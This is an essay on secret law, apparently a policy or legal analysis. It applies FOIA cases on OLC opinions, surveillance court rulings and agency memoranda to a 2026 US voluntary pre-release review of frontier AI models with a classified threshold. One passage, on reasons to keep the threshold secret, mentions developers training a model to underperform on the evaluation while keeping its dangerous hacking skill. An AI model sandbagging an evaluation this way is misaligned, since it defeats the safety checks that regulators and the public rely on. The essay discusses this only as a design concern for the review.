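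In that case the first premise is much weaker. A developer that knows the threshold can follow it, which satisfies Fuller's minimum of making the rule available to the affected party. The premise still applies to developers who haven't been told the threshold. Manes cites a free speech case in which the Supreme Court observed that people stay much further from an unclear boundary than they need to. A small laboratory that doesn't know the threshold might hold back a model that the rule would have allowed.

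An informed developer is also fairly well placed to contest a decision, at least compared with the people in Manes's account of the No-Fly List. One of them, a Stanford graduate student, was on the list because an FBI agent had misunderstood a form, and the mistake came to light only at a trial eight years after her case began. A developer that knows the threshold can point out that its model scored below it. But it cannot tell whether officials were more lenient with a rival, and it has no reason to complain if they are too lenient with it. An over-generous exemption harms competitors and anyone the model puts at risk, and they can't contest a decision they haven't heard of. Publication wouldn't fully solve this, because the June order gives nobody a right to sue under it.

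The third premise is the strongest because it does not depend on who must obey the law. Voters may want a stricter review or none at all, and telling six companies the rule does not help voters get either. It may leave voters worse off, since the companies can lobby on details that the public can't see. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework that most members of Congress had presumably never seen.

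As for the fourth premise, people can often manage by knowing what a rule means without reading its text. Most taxpayers, for example, never read the tax code. A one-page public statement of which models the AI review covers, how long it lasts and who may be exempt would serve all three abilities reasonably well, even if the framework itself stayed secret. The argument therefore supports publishing what a rule means more strongly than it supports releasing every document that contains the rule.

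### Four people without the rules

Protect Democracy filed sworn declarations with its lawsuit of 1 September, including four from people who say the secrecy affects decisions they have to make.

Tom Chavez is a founding partner of super{set}, a San Francisco firm that starts and invests in data and AI companies. When he decides whether to found a company, he has to consider what reviews its product must go through before it reaches customers. In *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (2026), he compares the framework with the privacy laws he worked under in Europe and America. Those laws were demanding, but he could read them, and some of his companies existed to solve problems the published rules had created. He also argues that secret rules favour established companies, because start-ups are not included in the meetings where officials explain them.

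California's SB 813 would set up a state commission and a voluntary system in which independent organisations check the safety of AI systems. State senator Josh Becker (2026), in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker*, says legislators could not decide whether to adopt the federal standards, add to them or depart from them, because no member of the Legislature was allowed to read them. The bill was close to its final votes, and legislators also had to consider reported federal claims that national policy may override state AI laws.

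Justin Hendrix edits Tech Policy Press, a non-profit publication. In *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026), he says he wants to investigate whether officials have given government insiders or benefactors better access, but that journalists cannot find this out without knowing who took part and on what terms. He does not allege that there was any favouritism.

Arthur Rothrock, a litigator, runs Legion, a small company that makes drafting software for lawyers. Two of his engineers were working with Fable 5 on 12 June when it stopped responding, and he had no access for eighteen days. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, Rothrock (2026) says he must now decide which model to build on, whether to take engineers off the product to prepare backups, and how to staff a company whose other developers all work in Canada. The June restriction covered foreign nationals, and he cannot tell whether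 the framework does too.

These first-hand accounts, given under penalty of perjury, are good evidence that particular people lacked information they wanted for decisions they had to make. They also show that the rule's effects reach well beyond the six developers who must obey it.

The four witnesses' statements prove less about the rules themselves. None of the four had read the framework, and much of what they say about it comes from press reports. Protect Democracy also chose them to persuade a judge that the records were urgent, so they are not a representative sample of investors or legislators. Chavez names no company that he decided against founding, and he says his firm is about to finance two. He and Rothrock describe making decisions with poor information, which is a real harm but a smaller one than being unable to decide at all.

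The declarations also cannot show that the records contain the answers. Rothrock most wants to know whether officials could switch off a model again without notice. In June they did so under export law, not under the voluntary review, so the seven-page framework may not mention such shutdowns. He concedes that the withheld records might reveal careful criteria that officials apply evenly. Evidence of harm from secrecy also cannot establish how much harm disclosure would do, which only the government can explain.

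### Whether the outcome is enough

One objection is that the public needs to know only the outcome. Voters can see whether a model is released, delayed or withdrawn, and can judge the government by that. John Elwood, a senior OLC lawyer, made a version of this argument to the Senate Judiciary Committee at the 2008 hearing. He said that a policy becomes public once officials adopt it, unless it is classified, and that Congress can then ask for its legal basis without seeing the confidential advice behind it.

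Voters cannot judge many outcomes of the AI review because they cannot see them. For example, officials may grant an exemption without announcing it, or a company may quietly change a model at an official's suggestion.

But the critics' main reply is that voters cannot amend a statute if they don't know what it means in practice. In May 2006, for example, the surveillance court secretly approved the bulk collection of phone records under section 215 of the Patriot Act. Manes recounts that campaigners who knew nothing of this lobbied hard when the section came up for renewal, but they worried mainly that the FBI would look at people's library records. Congress renewed the law twice before Edward Snowden revealed the court's interpretation in 2013. Two years later, Congress let the section lapse for two days and then passed a law to end the bulk programme.

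The campaigners knew that the court might interpret section 215, but not how, so they spent years arguing about the wrong problem.

Elwood had said that OLC's opinions do not bind Congress, which implies that Congress can override them by passing a law. Feingold asked him how Congress could do that without knowing what the opinions said. Elwood answered that officials would explain their position on any policy if asked. Feingold, a legislator for 26 years, said a general position was not enough, because he needed the exact reasoning to write a law that the executive could not get around.

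A partial answer to Feingold is that Congress can legislate about outcomes without knowing how officials interpret the current law. For example, it could limit each review of an AI model to 30 days, whatever any earlier law means. That would work as long as officials read the new law in its ordinary sense. But if they privately decided that a review begins only when they declare a developer's submission complete, a model could wait 90 days despite the 30-day limit, and voters who noticed the delay would not know which words to change.

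## The view that confidential advice and individual rulings are not secret law

Government lawyers can answer Feingold by arguing that most of the documents critics complain about aren't law. They regard a legal opinion as advice to an official who has yet to decide, and a letter to one company as settling only that company's case. If they are right, the unpublished AI documents may deserve the same protection as a client's legal advice or a company's business records.

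### Advice before a decision

In its 2010 statement of best practices, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) argued for keeping some of its opinions confidential. OLC presumes that it should publish its significant opinions "fully and promptly", and it promises not to withhold one merely to avoid embarrassment or hide possible mistakes. But it declines to publish when disclosure would reveal national security information, interfere with law enforcement, or expose internal deliberations or a client's confidences.

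OLC's main example is an agency that proposes something, learns from OLC that it would be illegal, and drops the idea. If OLC routinely published its advice on legally doubtful proposals, officials would hesitate to ask for it while they were still developing a policy, which is when a lawyer's objection is most useful.

Suppose Commerce Department officials asked whether they could require an export licence for every frontier model, and OLC said the law didn't allow it. If they dropped the plan, no developer would be subject to a new rule. But if OLC said yes and the officials sent out the letters, confidentiality would hide the interpretation of export law that had forced companies to restrict their products. There is a good reason to keep the advice private in the first case, but a much weaker one in the second.

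In *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, filed in September 2014, Verrilli, Delery and colleagues at the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that mandatory disclosure would make OLC's lawyers less candid and agencies less willing to consult them. Three months earlier, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, had rejected a similar argument in *The New York Times Company v. United States* (2014). Judge Jon Newman wrote that the argument "proves too much", because if courts accepted it, no agency could ever lose the privilege, and he added, "We need not fear that OLC will lack for clients." But Newman was considering one opinion that officials had already relied on in public, so his answer doesn't settle what would happen if OLC had to publish everything.

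There is a little evidence that officials do hold back. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice*, Judge Henderson (2019) cites a 2015 Politico report. According to its headline, an official said that worries about FOIA "dampen requests for formal legal opinions". OLC also gives controlling advice orally and by email, so an agency that fears publication can get an answer without a formal opinion. A strict duty to publish formal opinions might therefore leave the public with fewer to read.

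### What an agency may do and what it decides to do

The government also argues that OLC does not make the final decision. Verrilli and colleagues said that OLC has no authority to set policy, and that its opinions are "controlling" only because agencies customarily follow the advice they ask for. If OLC advises an agency that it may do something, the agency can still decide not to.

This argument succeeded in *EFF v. Department of Justice*. The department's inspector general had found that the FBI sometimes got records from telephone companies using letters that ignored the procedures in the surveillance statutes. The FBI then claimed for the first time that it didn't need to follow those procedures for certain records in national security investigations, and it asked OLC for advice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, requested OLC's opinion under FOIA. In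 January 2014 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let the department withhold all of it as advice given before a decision. The court reasoned that the FBI had been free to reject the tactics OLC considered lawful and had declined, "for the time being", to use them. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case that October (Opila, 2017, *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice*).

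Privacy SOS's *Federal court rules in favor of secret law* quotes a brief in which EFF had argued that the opinion was a binding statement of how the department interpreted surveillance law. The court responded by discussing the FBI's policy, but a telephone customer might reasonably want to know what the FBI was allowed to do, which OLC had answered. The FBI could have begun using the power later without announcing it. The inspector general had recommended telling Congress about the opinion for much the same reason.

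The argument is also stronger for advice that permits an action than for advice that forbids one. If OLC told the Commerce Department that no statute let it control open AI models, officials who followed that advice would have no decision left to make.

The New York case had the opposite outcome. Two *New York Times* reporters and the American Civil Liberties Union had asked for OLC's legal analysis of targeted killings. The main document was a 41-page memorandum explaining why it would be lawful to kill Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen whom officials considered a terrorist leader. David Barron, the acting head of OLC, had signed it on 16 July 2010, the same date as his statement of best practices.

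The Second Circuit ordered the department to release the legal analysis with some redactions, because officials had already made its reasoning public. They had defended the killings in speeches, and John Brennan had told a Senate committee that OLC's advice set "the legal boundaries within which we can operate". The department had also released a 16-page paper with nearly the same reasoning. The court did not decide whether officials could have classified the legal analysis in the first place. It later let the department withhold other documents in the same litigation, according to Limb (2019), in *New York Times Co. v. United States Department of Justice*.

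The two rulings are compatible, since the FBI had disowned its opinion while officials in the other case had publicly relied on theirs. But together they give officials a reason to stay silent, because explaining a secret opinion to the public may force them to release it, while they can probably keep it secret if they follow it quietly. When Protect Democracy sued over the AI framework, officials had not publicly named the statute behind it, so they had disclosed very little.

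### Lawsuits for all of OLC's opinions

Other groups have tried to get OLC's opinions in bulk under FOIA's "reading-room" provision, which requires agencies to post certain documents online without waiting for a request. These include final opinions and orders in the cases an agency decides, and interpretations the agency has adopted.

Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, first sought an order making OLC publish all the documents the provision covers, which CREW believed included OLC's formal opinions. It lost in 2017 because it had sued under the general statute on agency procedure, which is available only when no other law offers an adequate remedy. Judge Tatel (2017), in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice*, held that FOIA offered one. Under FOIA, a court could order OLC to give CREW its existing and future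 opinions, but not to post them for everyone. The court didn't decide whether the opinions were law.

CREW sued again under FOIA for all of OLC's formal written opinions, and lost in 2019. CREW had described the opinions as "controlling", "authoritative" and "binding". Henderson held that these descriptions were not enough, because an opinion becomes an agency's working law (the positions it actually applies) only when the agency adopts it. But she was sceptical of the department's claim that no formal OLC opinion had ever met this test. CREW complained that outsiders could hardly know which opinions agencies had adopted. Henderson replied that CREW could have requested opinions on specific subjects.

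A second watchdog group, Campaign for Accountability, narrowed its request to opinions that settle disputes between agencies, opinions about private people's rights, and opinions about duties an agency has no discretion to refuse. In 2024 a trial judge ordered the department to disclose the opinions on disputes between agencies. The D.C. Circuit reversed that order on 17 October 2025, so the group obtained none of the opinions it sought.

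In *Campaign for Accountability v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Pan (2025) gave two main reasons. First, OLC doesn't decide cases, because its opinions don't order anyone to do anything, concern future conduct, and give outsiders no chance to take part. Second, agencies don't adopt an opinion merely by asking for it. Campaign for Accountability had pointed out that OLC makes an agency promise in writing to follow an opinion before OLC will issue it. Pan answered that adoption depends on how the agency uses the advice afterwards. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented Campaign for Accountability, calls these opinions the government's authoritative law and says OLC has published only a fraction of them.

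The agency's written promise to accept OLC's answer before seeing it makes it harder to say that the agency still chooses. It can choose among the options OLC considers lawful, and sometimes there are several. In 1989, for example, OLC told the Environmental Protection Agency that it could adopt any of three interpretations of a clean-air provision. But when OLC says that the law requires one particular thing, the agency has very little left to decide.

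Pan accepted that a particular opinion can still become working law if an agency treats it as authoritative and uses it to guide later decisions. She cited an earlier case in which the tax authority had given its lawyers' memoranda to staff as guides. So if the Commerce Department gave its licensing staff an OLC opinion on when access to a hosted AI model counts as an "export", that opinion would probably be working law. But someone outside the department would first have to find out that the staff were using it.

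### Letters to one company

These cases give the government much less support for keeping its letters to AI developers secret. Quoting an earlier court decision, Verrilli and colleagues accepted that agencies must disclose documents that are binding on the public or "require particular conduct or forbearance by any member of the public", but said OLC opinions were different because they do not regulate the public. Lutnick's letter of 12 June did regulate a private company. Pan also notes that federal law counts a licensing decision as an "order", so a letter granting or refusing a licence looks more like the orders agencies must post than like legal advice. The argument that such a letter is only advice therefore does not protect it from disclosure, though FOIA's exemptions for classified and commercial information may still apply.

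Regulators have a better argument for individual rulings. If the rule is public, a decision about one model mostly concerns the facts of that model, much as a sealed search warrant concerns one suspect. The next developer can read the same rule and have officials assess its model afresh. The argument holds as long as officials don't treat the earlier ruling as a precedent or use it to reinterpret the public rule.

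### Secret text without legal force

The Federation of American Scientists' newsletter had called the classified annexes to the yearly intelligence bills secret law. According to the federation's *ODNI*, Robert Litt, who was general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence, replied that the term fit only each annex's schedule of how much money Congress authorises, which has legal force because the published act incorporates it. The rest contains a committee's views and has no more force than any other committee report, though Litt said agencies would ordinarily follow it out of respect for Congress.

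The Federation of American Scientists accepted the correction. A congressional staff member agreed with Litt about the law but said the committees "very much expect" the executive branch to follow the rest too, and that it does. The staff member considered the text binding "in practical terms".

By Litt's test, the AI threshold resembles the schedule. The published executive order lets the NSA director determine which models are "covered", and the threshold fills that gap. The seven-page framework is more like the rest of the annex, since Trump told officials to design it but did not make its wording part of the order. This difference would matter to a judge deciding whether to enforce the framework, but much less to a developer trying to predict what officials will do, because officials may follow the framework as closely as they follow the threshold.

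### Reasons to hide an AI threshold

The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in a client alert that, because the threshold is classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. There are still at least two good arguments for keeping the threshold secret.

One risk of publishing the threshold is that foreign governments could learn what worries American officials. How much they learn depends on how officials word it. An adversary would learn almost nothing from a score of 60 on an unnamed test, but might infer from a threshold such as "can shut down a water utility without human help" that water utilities are poorly defended. Voters, however, would also learn almost nothing from the bare score. Officials could instead publish a general description, for example that the review covers models as good as a skilled professional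 at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. They could keep the tests and likely targets secret.

The other argument is that developers would train their models to score just below a published threshold. If the threshold were 60, a developer whose model scored 64 might remove some of the model's hacking skill until it scored 58, which would be partly what the rule was for. Or the developer might teach the model to do badly on the test while keeping the skill. That would defeat the rule, but the developer would need to know or guess what was in the test, not just the threshold.

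Secrecy also doesn't stop the developers best placed to aim just below the threshold. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers, and the companies with the strongest models are the most likely to receive them. Publishing a threshold of 60 could still lead several developers to aim for 59, and a model that scores 59 is hardly safer than one that scores 61. Officials could reduce this problem by changing the tests regularly and reviewing some models that score slightly below the threshold.

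### Trade secrets and early questions

A developer that submits an unreleased model gives officials access to some of its most valuable property. The June order calls for confidentiality and intellectual property protections, but Ropes & Gray warned that the details were still undecided and advised developers to examine them before joining. If developers expected officials to publish their files, many would refuse to take part, and the government would learn less about dangerous models.

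This is a strong reason to protect the facts in a file, but officials can often separate those facts from the legal reasoning. In the al-Awlaki case, the Second Circuit withheld the whole section that described intelligence about him and released most of the five sections of legal analysis. If judges could do that with a memorandum about a targeted killing, officials can probably do it with most AI rulings. It would be harder where only a few companies build the strongest models, because rivals might recognise a developer from one technical detail. Delaying publication until the model is on sale would help. The Office of Legal Counsel already reconsiders publishing an opinion later when a delay may solve the problem.

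Privacy may also encourage developers to ask for guidance sooner. Suppose a laboratory finds halfway through training that its model can break into systems it was never trained to attack. The laboratory might want to ask officials whether the review covers the model and what precautions they expect. If the question could become public, the laboratory's lawyers might advise it to wait, since competitors and investors could learn about the problem.

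This is OLC's argument about candour applied to companies, and it is stronger here because a laboratory can stay out of a voluntary review, while an agency that wants authoritative legal advice has few alternatives to OLC. Officials can address this by keeping the question private and publishing any general rule in the reply. For example, they could announce that giving a model to fifty business customers counts as "release" without saying who asked. This would also help smaller developers, who may not ask early if they don't know that the review applies to them or whom to contact.

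### Whether developers can refuse

The government's simplest argument is that nobody has to take part, since the June order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. If a developer can refuse without consequences, the framework is more like a contract than a law, and businesses and governments often negotiate contracts in private.

Ropes & Gray doubted that the arrangement would stay voluntary in practice. The firm wrote that when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, its terms tend to become the expected standard, and companies that stay out may face informal pressure or reputational damage. It compared the order with California's AI certification rules, which apply only to companies selling to the state but could influence the wider market.

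Federal purchasing could have a similar effect. The order tells officials to help federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure get access to cybersecurity services, including covered frontier models. A developer that refused a review might worry about losing those customers. But this is a guess about how officials would behave, and a developer with few government customers might not care.

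Export controls are a more serious threat, because officials used them against Anthropic in June and lifted them after the company agreed to conditions. Anthropic, a leading developer, also offered the government access to its models before release, which is the framework's main request of developers. It made this offer before the framework existed, soon after officials had shown that they could stop it from selling its products.

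This doesn't prove that the framework is compulsory. Lutnick acted under older export laws, reportedly because of a specific fault in Fable 5's safeguards, not because Anthropic had refused a review. The companies that agreed to the framework in August may have wanted its benefits, including early contact with officials and help choosing trusted partners. They may also have hoped a review would protect them from a sudden export letter, but in that case part of the framework's appeal came from the government's power to send one.

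The best test of whether the framework is voluntary would be how officials treat a developer that could have submitted a covered model for review but released it without one. "Voluntary" would be fairly accurate if they left the developer alone and kept buying its products. But if they threatened it with export controls or cancelled its contracts because it had refused, the framework's unpublished terms would in practice be conditions for doing business.

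## The view that secret interpretations are tolerable under public limits

Officials may have good reasons to keep some of the framework's unpublished terms secret for a time, even if companies have little real choice about accepting them. Dakota Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State, has proposed public limits on that kind of secrecy. His two-page 2016 brief, *How Americans Can Regulate Secret Lawmaking by the U.S. Government*, lists three choices for Americans: end secret law, live with it as it is, or regulate it better. His proposals apply if the country decides to keep some secret law.

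The case for keeping some secret law rests partly on history. In Just Security, Rudesill points out that Congress began writing secret law in the late 1970s to restrain the intelligence agencies, after investigations into their abuses. If all law had to be public, some of it might be too general to control a secret operation in detail. Publication can also defeat a rule's purpose. His example is the date price controls take effect, since sellers who knew it could raise their prices the day before.

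### Rudesill's rules for secret law

Rudesill developed his principles in a law review article, "Coming to Terms with Secret Law", and summarised them in a second essay for Just Security. The most important is that published law, as the public understands it, prevails over secret law. He argues that people can't choose their laws or plan their conduct unless the law they can read is the one that controls. Government lawyers writing a secret opinion would therefore have to adopt the interpretation that the public would expect. They could use secret law to limit the government's powers but not to enlarge them. The secret interpretation of "relevant" that allowed the bulk collection of phone records would have broken both rules.

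He also rules out secret criminal law, because nobody can avoid committing a crime they have no way of knowing about. He calls this the Anti-Kafka Principle and extends it to any secret law that imposes duties on the public. The principle also forbids officials from using a secret legal authority to silence a citizen, since people must be free to campaign against laws that affect them.

Rudesill's next principle would allow secret law only as a shallow secret, one that the public knows exists. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, treats depth as a matter of degree, depending on how many people know of a secret, what sort of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. Rudesill rejects deeply secret law because the officials who write it have nobody to check their work. Under his proposal, the executive branch would have to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's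 official journal, whenever it created an unpublished legal authority. His model notice gives the issuing office, an index number, the agencies concerned, several dates and a one-word subject, "Surveillance". Voters who saw the notice could ask their representatives to read the law itself.

The notice would also state when the secret law expires and when officials will publish it. Rudesill suggests four years for both, to match a presidential term. A new administration can currently rely on secret opinions it has never reviewed, and he wants sitting officials to take responsibility for any they keep in force.

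Finally, Congress would see all secret law, because it cannot legislate sensibly without knowing what the law already is. Each branch would review its secret law at several stages, with help from a corps of career lawyers cleared to read all of it.

Rudesill later asked for more disclosure. In *Congress Must Heed Koh's Call to Surface Secret Law*, an essay Just Security published between Donald Trump's re-election and his second term, he supported a bill to make the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) publish its opinions. He thought Congress should then make the whole executive branch publish every new binding interpretation of law, whether in full, with redactions, or as an unclassified summary. Congress had imposed a similar duty in 2015, but mainly on the surveillance court.

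### The Brennan Center's tighter limits

In her Brennan Center report, Goitein adopts much of Rudesill's scheme but doubts that officials would police themselves. She would therefore move most decisions about secret law from the agency that wrote it to a panel drawn from several agencies. An existing panel of this kind hears appeals from people whose requests for classified records an agency has refused, and about 75 per cent of those appeals had succeeded. Steven Aftergood explains that the panel's members all want to protect real secrets but have no interest in sparing another agency embarrassment.

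Goitein would also set a higher standard for keeping a law secret than for classifying a fact. Officials can classify a fact if they reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security. To keep a law secret, they would have to show that disclosure was "highly likely" to lead to death, serious injury, or significant economic or property damage.

Her proposals would prohibit some kinds of secret law regardless of the panel's view. She accepts Rudesill's ban on secret crimes and duties, and would extend it to pure legal analysis and to interpretations that free the executive branch from a statute. She agrees with him that secret law should give way to public law, but thinks lawyers could easily evade his rule, because those who stretch a statute rarely admit to contradicting it. Her more objective test would forbid a secret interpretation that contradicts most public case law or has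 none to support it.

Goitein keeps the four-year limit but doesn't think it is enough on its own. Emily Berman, a law professor in Houston, had observed that Congress tends to renew expiring national security laws automatically. Goitein would therefore allow only two renewals, each requiring the panel's unanimous approval, so no law could stay secret for more than 12 years. A public index would list every secret law by date and general subject, so people could request the text under FOIA and sue if an agency refused. Congress and the agency's inspector general would promptly receive the law itself.

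### Secret opinions that bind nobody

In *Stare Decisis and Secret Law*, Boeglin and Taranto (2015) argue that secret opinions should not bind later judges. Under stare decisis, judges must follow earlier decisions, even ones they find unpersuasive. Boeglin and Taranto argue that the surveillance court and the review court above it should publish every opinion that has this binding force.

This wouldn't affect most of the surveillance court's work, because a single judge decides each application and that decision probably doesn't bind the other judges. It would affect decisions by all eleven judges sitting together and decisions by the review court.

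Lawyers usually defend precedent on three grounds, and Boeglin and Taranto find all of them weak when the opinions are secret. Precedent makes the law stable and knowable, but the public cannot know a secret opinion. It reassures people that judges are following principles, but outsiders cannot check whether a secret court does. It also respects Congress, which can change an interpretation it dislikes. But members may not have read a secret opinion, and voters who don't know about it won't press them to act. Because secrecy makes mistakes harder for outsiders to correct, there is more reason to let later judges correct them.

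Boeglin and Taranto concede that intelligence agencies rely on secret rulings and that precedent helps a court treat similar cases alike. But they expect judges to remain fairly consistent even if secret opinions aren't binding, because earlier opinions can still persuade them and the same judges see similar questions repeatedly. This answers the worry about consistency, but it also suggests that their reform would change less than they hope. If judges follow old secret opinions out of habit, a bad one could influence rulings for years without being binding.

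### An imagined release ruling

Suppose a laboratory has agreed to submit its covered models for the 30-day review. It improves a model that officials reviewed four months ago, and the new version scores above the threshold. The laboratory asks whether it has to wait for another review. Officials reply in confidence that an improved version of a reviewed model is not a new model, so the laboratory may release it immediately.

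Skipping the review doesn't contradict the published order's time limit, because "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum. The interpretation of "model" is more doubtful. Most readers would probably assume that the order covers any model above the threshold, including an improved version of an old one. If so, Rudesill's rule that public law prevails would require officials either to follow that reading or to publish their own.

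His ban on using secret law to expand the government's power would not cover this ruling, because officials are giving up a chance to examine the model. The ban suits surveillance, where people mostly fear that the government will do too much, but when the government exempts a dangerous product, the risk is that it will do too little.

The Anti-Kafka Principle would also allow the ruling, because the ruling spares the laboratory a wait and creates no crime. The answer would change if officials also ordered the laboratory to keep quiet, citing an unpublished authority.

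The principle could be harder to reconcile with the classified threshold. A threshold for a voluntary review imposes no duty by itself. But Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, objected that a developer can decline the review but not the label of "covered frontier model" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. If Conner is right, the threshold imposes duties on developers, and Rudesill's principle would forbid officials to keep it secret.

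Under the notice rule, officials would announce that they had made an unpublished ruling about pre-release review of AI models. If they described its subject as briefly as Rudesill does in his model notice, readers couldn't tell whether the ruling exempted a laboratory or restricted one. Adding the word "exemption" would tell the public much more and reveal almost nothing about the model. Officials might also deny that a letter to one laboratory needs a notice. Rudesill's definition of secret law is broad enough to include such a letter, but he says scholars still need to work out when an executive document is "law-like" enough for his rules to apply.

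A one-year limit would suit rulings about AI better than a four-year one. If officials made this ruling in December 2026, it would expire in December 2030. The model would be long out of date by then, but laboratories might have released dozens of improved versions under the same interpretation. The ruling would also last almost two years into the next presidential term. In the brief, Rudesill partly deals with this by asking every new administration to decide whether to keep the secret law it inherits.

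Congress would see the ruling itself. A committee could then ask how many models officials had exempted in this way, and members who disliked the answer could write a law defining "model" to include improved versions.

Goitein would have officials publish the interpretation at once, because no public case law supports it and disclosing that "an improved version is not a new model" does not seem highly likely to get anyone killed. Officials might argue that her test doesn't cover an executive order, since she wrote it for interpretations of statutes. If they applied Boeglin and Taranto's approach to themselves, they could keep the ruling secret, but only if they considered the next laboratory's request afresh.

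| When the public would learn it | Rudesill's original rules | Goitein's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| At once | That an unpublished ruling on AI review exists, who made it and when it expires | The same, and the interpretation of "model" |
| Later | The interpretation, after four years unless officials renew it | Any other part of the rule that the panel had allowed officials to withhold, after 12 years at most |
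| Perhaps never | The laboratory's name, the model's score and the test questions | The same facts |

Under Rudesill's later proposal, the public would get at least a summary of the interpretation much sooner. Both writers focus mainly on classified information and say little about trade secrets, so a laboratory could still ask officials to withhold facts on that ground.

### Objections from both sides

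Critics of secrecy fear that limits would make secret law seem legitimate, because officials could cite a notice and an expiry date as proof that they had acted properly, even though no outsider had judged the rule itself. Berman, whom Goitein cites, gives this fear some support by arguing that expiry dates can make legislators more willing to pass controversial security laws, because the laws seem temporary. Notices also wouldn't show whether a secret rule was lawful. Condon (2014) argues in *Illegal Secrets* that officials have a strong incentive to hide unlawful conduct, and that neither the law on access to information nor the wider debate about secrecy adequately explains when they may do so.

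Rudesill answers that secret law already exists, often without any notice, and that abolishing it could leave secret operations governed by less law. This argument is persuasive for spying, where the details of a rule may reveal the method, but less so for the imagined AI ruling, because officials could publish their interpretation in one sentence without describing the model.

Goitein takes the critics' worry more seriously. She calls her proposals an experiment and would compare the number of secret rules with the number of published ones. If secrecy became common and tighter limits failed, she would ban secret law altogether. But she admits there is no "magic number" for how much secrecy is too much, so officials could always say it was too early for a ban.

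Defenders of secrecy object that even a notice can reveal something secret. Goitein quotes the Second Circuit as accepting that the mere existence of legal analysis about a planned operation could sometimes reveal that the operation was likely. In CERL's *Conjuring a 'First Amendment right of public access' to FISC court decisions*, George Croner warns that opening the surveillance court's opinions to the public would be dangerous for American intelligence.

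The small number of leading AI laboratories adds to the risk. If officials published a notice of an exemption on Monday and a laboratory released a model on Thursday, most people in the industry would guess which model had skipped the review. A hostile government could then search that model for dangerous skills that American officials hadn't looked for.

Goitein replies that officials have exaggerated this kind of danger before. The Bush administration kept its warrantless wiretapping programme secret, supposedly because it would stop working if people knew about it. After leaks revealed it, officials asked Congress to authorise the programme in a public law and continued to praise its results. This shows that the programme remained useful after disclosure, though some targets may have changed their behaviour.

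A general notice would reveal less about AI than one did about wiretapping, because everyone already knows the review exists. Officials could also publish notices in quarterly batches, giving the number of exemptions but not their dates. That would make it harder to identify a particular model, but voters might learn of an exemption only after the model had been on sale for weeks.

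## Whether confidential rulings become precedent

Public notices and expiry dates matter much more if officials use one confidential ruling to decide the next case than if each ruling affects only one model. Rulings used this way could grow into a body of rules known only to officials and a few companies. A ruling can guide later decisions without being binding, so an agency can truthfully say that none of its confidential rulings binds anyone while its staff follow them every day. How staff use the rulings is therefore better evidence of whether they have become precedent than what the agency calls them.

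### How one answer becomes a rule

Suppose a laboratory asks whether the American subsidiary of a foreign bank may be a trusted partner with early access to a model. The published rules are unclear, and an official replies by email that it may. The official has then decided what an unclear term means, at least for that bank.

A month later a second laboratory proposes a similar subsidiary. The reviewer finds the first email and gives the same answer, which saves work and treats like cases alike. Both banks hire people to work with the models, and the laboratories draw up their next lists assuming that foreign ownership is no obstacle. As the emails pile up, someone sorts them by subject so that new reviewers can find them. When a more cautious official takes over, she finds it easier to approve a third bank than to explain a change to her superiors and two laboratories.

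These officials have made a rule without anyone deciding to make one. A confidential ruling becomes precedent only if staff reuse it in later cases. Keeping it on file is not enough if nobody consults the file, and neither is a company's reliance on it if officials never apply it to anyone else.

### Advice that energy auditors could reject

Nearly every step of this process appears in *Coastal States Gas Corporation v. Department of Energy*, a 1980 D.C. Circuit decision about oil price controls. After the 1973 oil embargo, federal officials set up ten regional offices to enforce petroleum pricing and allocation rules. The rules were very complicated, and the auditors who checked companies' books weren't lawyers. An auditor unsure what a rule meant could write to the regional office's lawyers, who replied with a short memorandum applying the rule to the facts. Coastal States requested these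 unpublished memoranda under FOIA in 1975 and 1976, and the Department of Energy withheld about 1,500 of them.

In one memorandum from September 1975, a lawyer worked out the maximum price a filling station could charge for gasoline after its supplier took it over. For part of the answer, the lawyer cited the regional office's replies to two earlier requests, numbers 57 and 61.

The department argued that the memoranda weren't binding, because it had a separate, published procedure for formal interpretations and its auditors were free to reject the lawyers' advice. Its own managers' testimony undermined this argument. One testified that auditors routinely followed the opinions and took any disagreement to a higher office. Larry White, who directed compliance work from Dallas, said the opinions were not compulsory. But the same lawyers would later review any order against the company, and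 White conceded that an auditor who ignored their opinions had "no assurance that his case is going to get out".

Judge Wald found other signs that the memoranda served as precedent. Some offices indexed them by subject and gave them to new staff. Lawyers "amended" or "rescinded" old ones, which they would have had little reason to do if staff could disregard them. Steven Segal, a Houston attorney, swore that officials had cited an opinion to him by number and told him it was binding, although it came from the audit of a different firm. The court concluded that the department had created a body of secret law, regardless of its lawyers' formal powers, and ordered the release of most of the memoranda.

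Wald contrasted the memoranda with recommendations that staff send to a superior for a decision. Only the superior's decision can guide later cases, so the recommendation sets no precedent. In the AI review, a reviewer's note proposing a trusted partner would probably not be precedent, but the reply could be if reviewers kept and reused it.

The court's findings have some limits because practice varied between offices, Segal described a single incident, and the department did a poor job of meeting its burden of proof. But the most damaging evidence came from the department's own managers, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the lawyers' influence.

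### Thirty thousand private answers a year

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ran a much larger system of private rulings. A taxpayer planning a transaction could ask the national office how the IRS would tax it, and the office replied with a letter ruling that interpreted the law and applied it to the facts the taxpayer had described. According to a 1973 court decision reproduced in Tax Notes (2000), the IRS issued about 30,000 letter rulings a year but published only about 650 formal rulings. The IRS warned taxpayers not to rely on a letter addressed to someone else.

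In February 1972 a non-profit group called Tax Analysts and Advocates asked for the IRS's private rulings on the word "mining". Mineral producers could deduct a percentage of their income from mining, so their tax bills depended on which processes counted as mining. The IRS had been deciding this privately. It had two unpublished letter rulings, eight memoranda of "technical advice" to its district offices about particular taxpayers, and six index cards.

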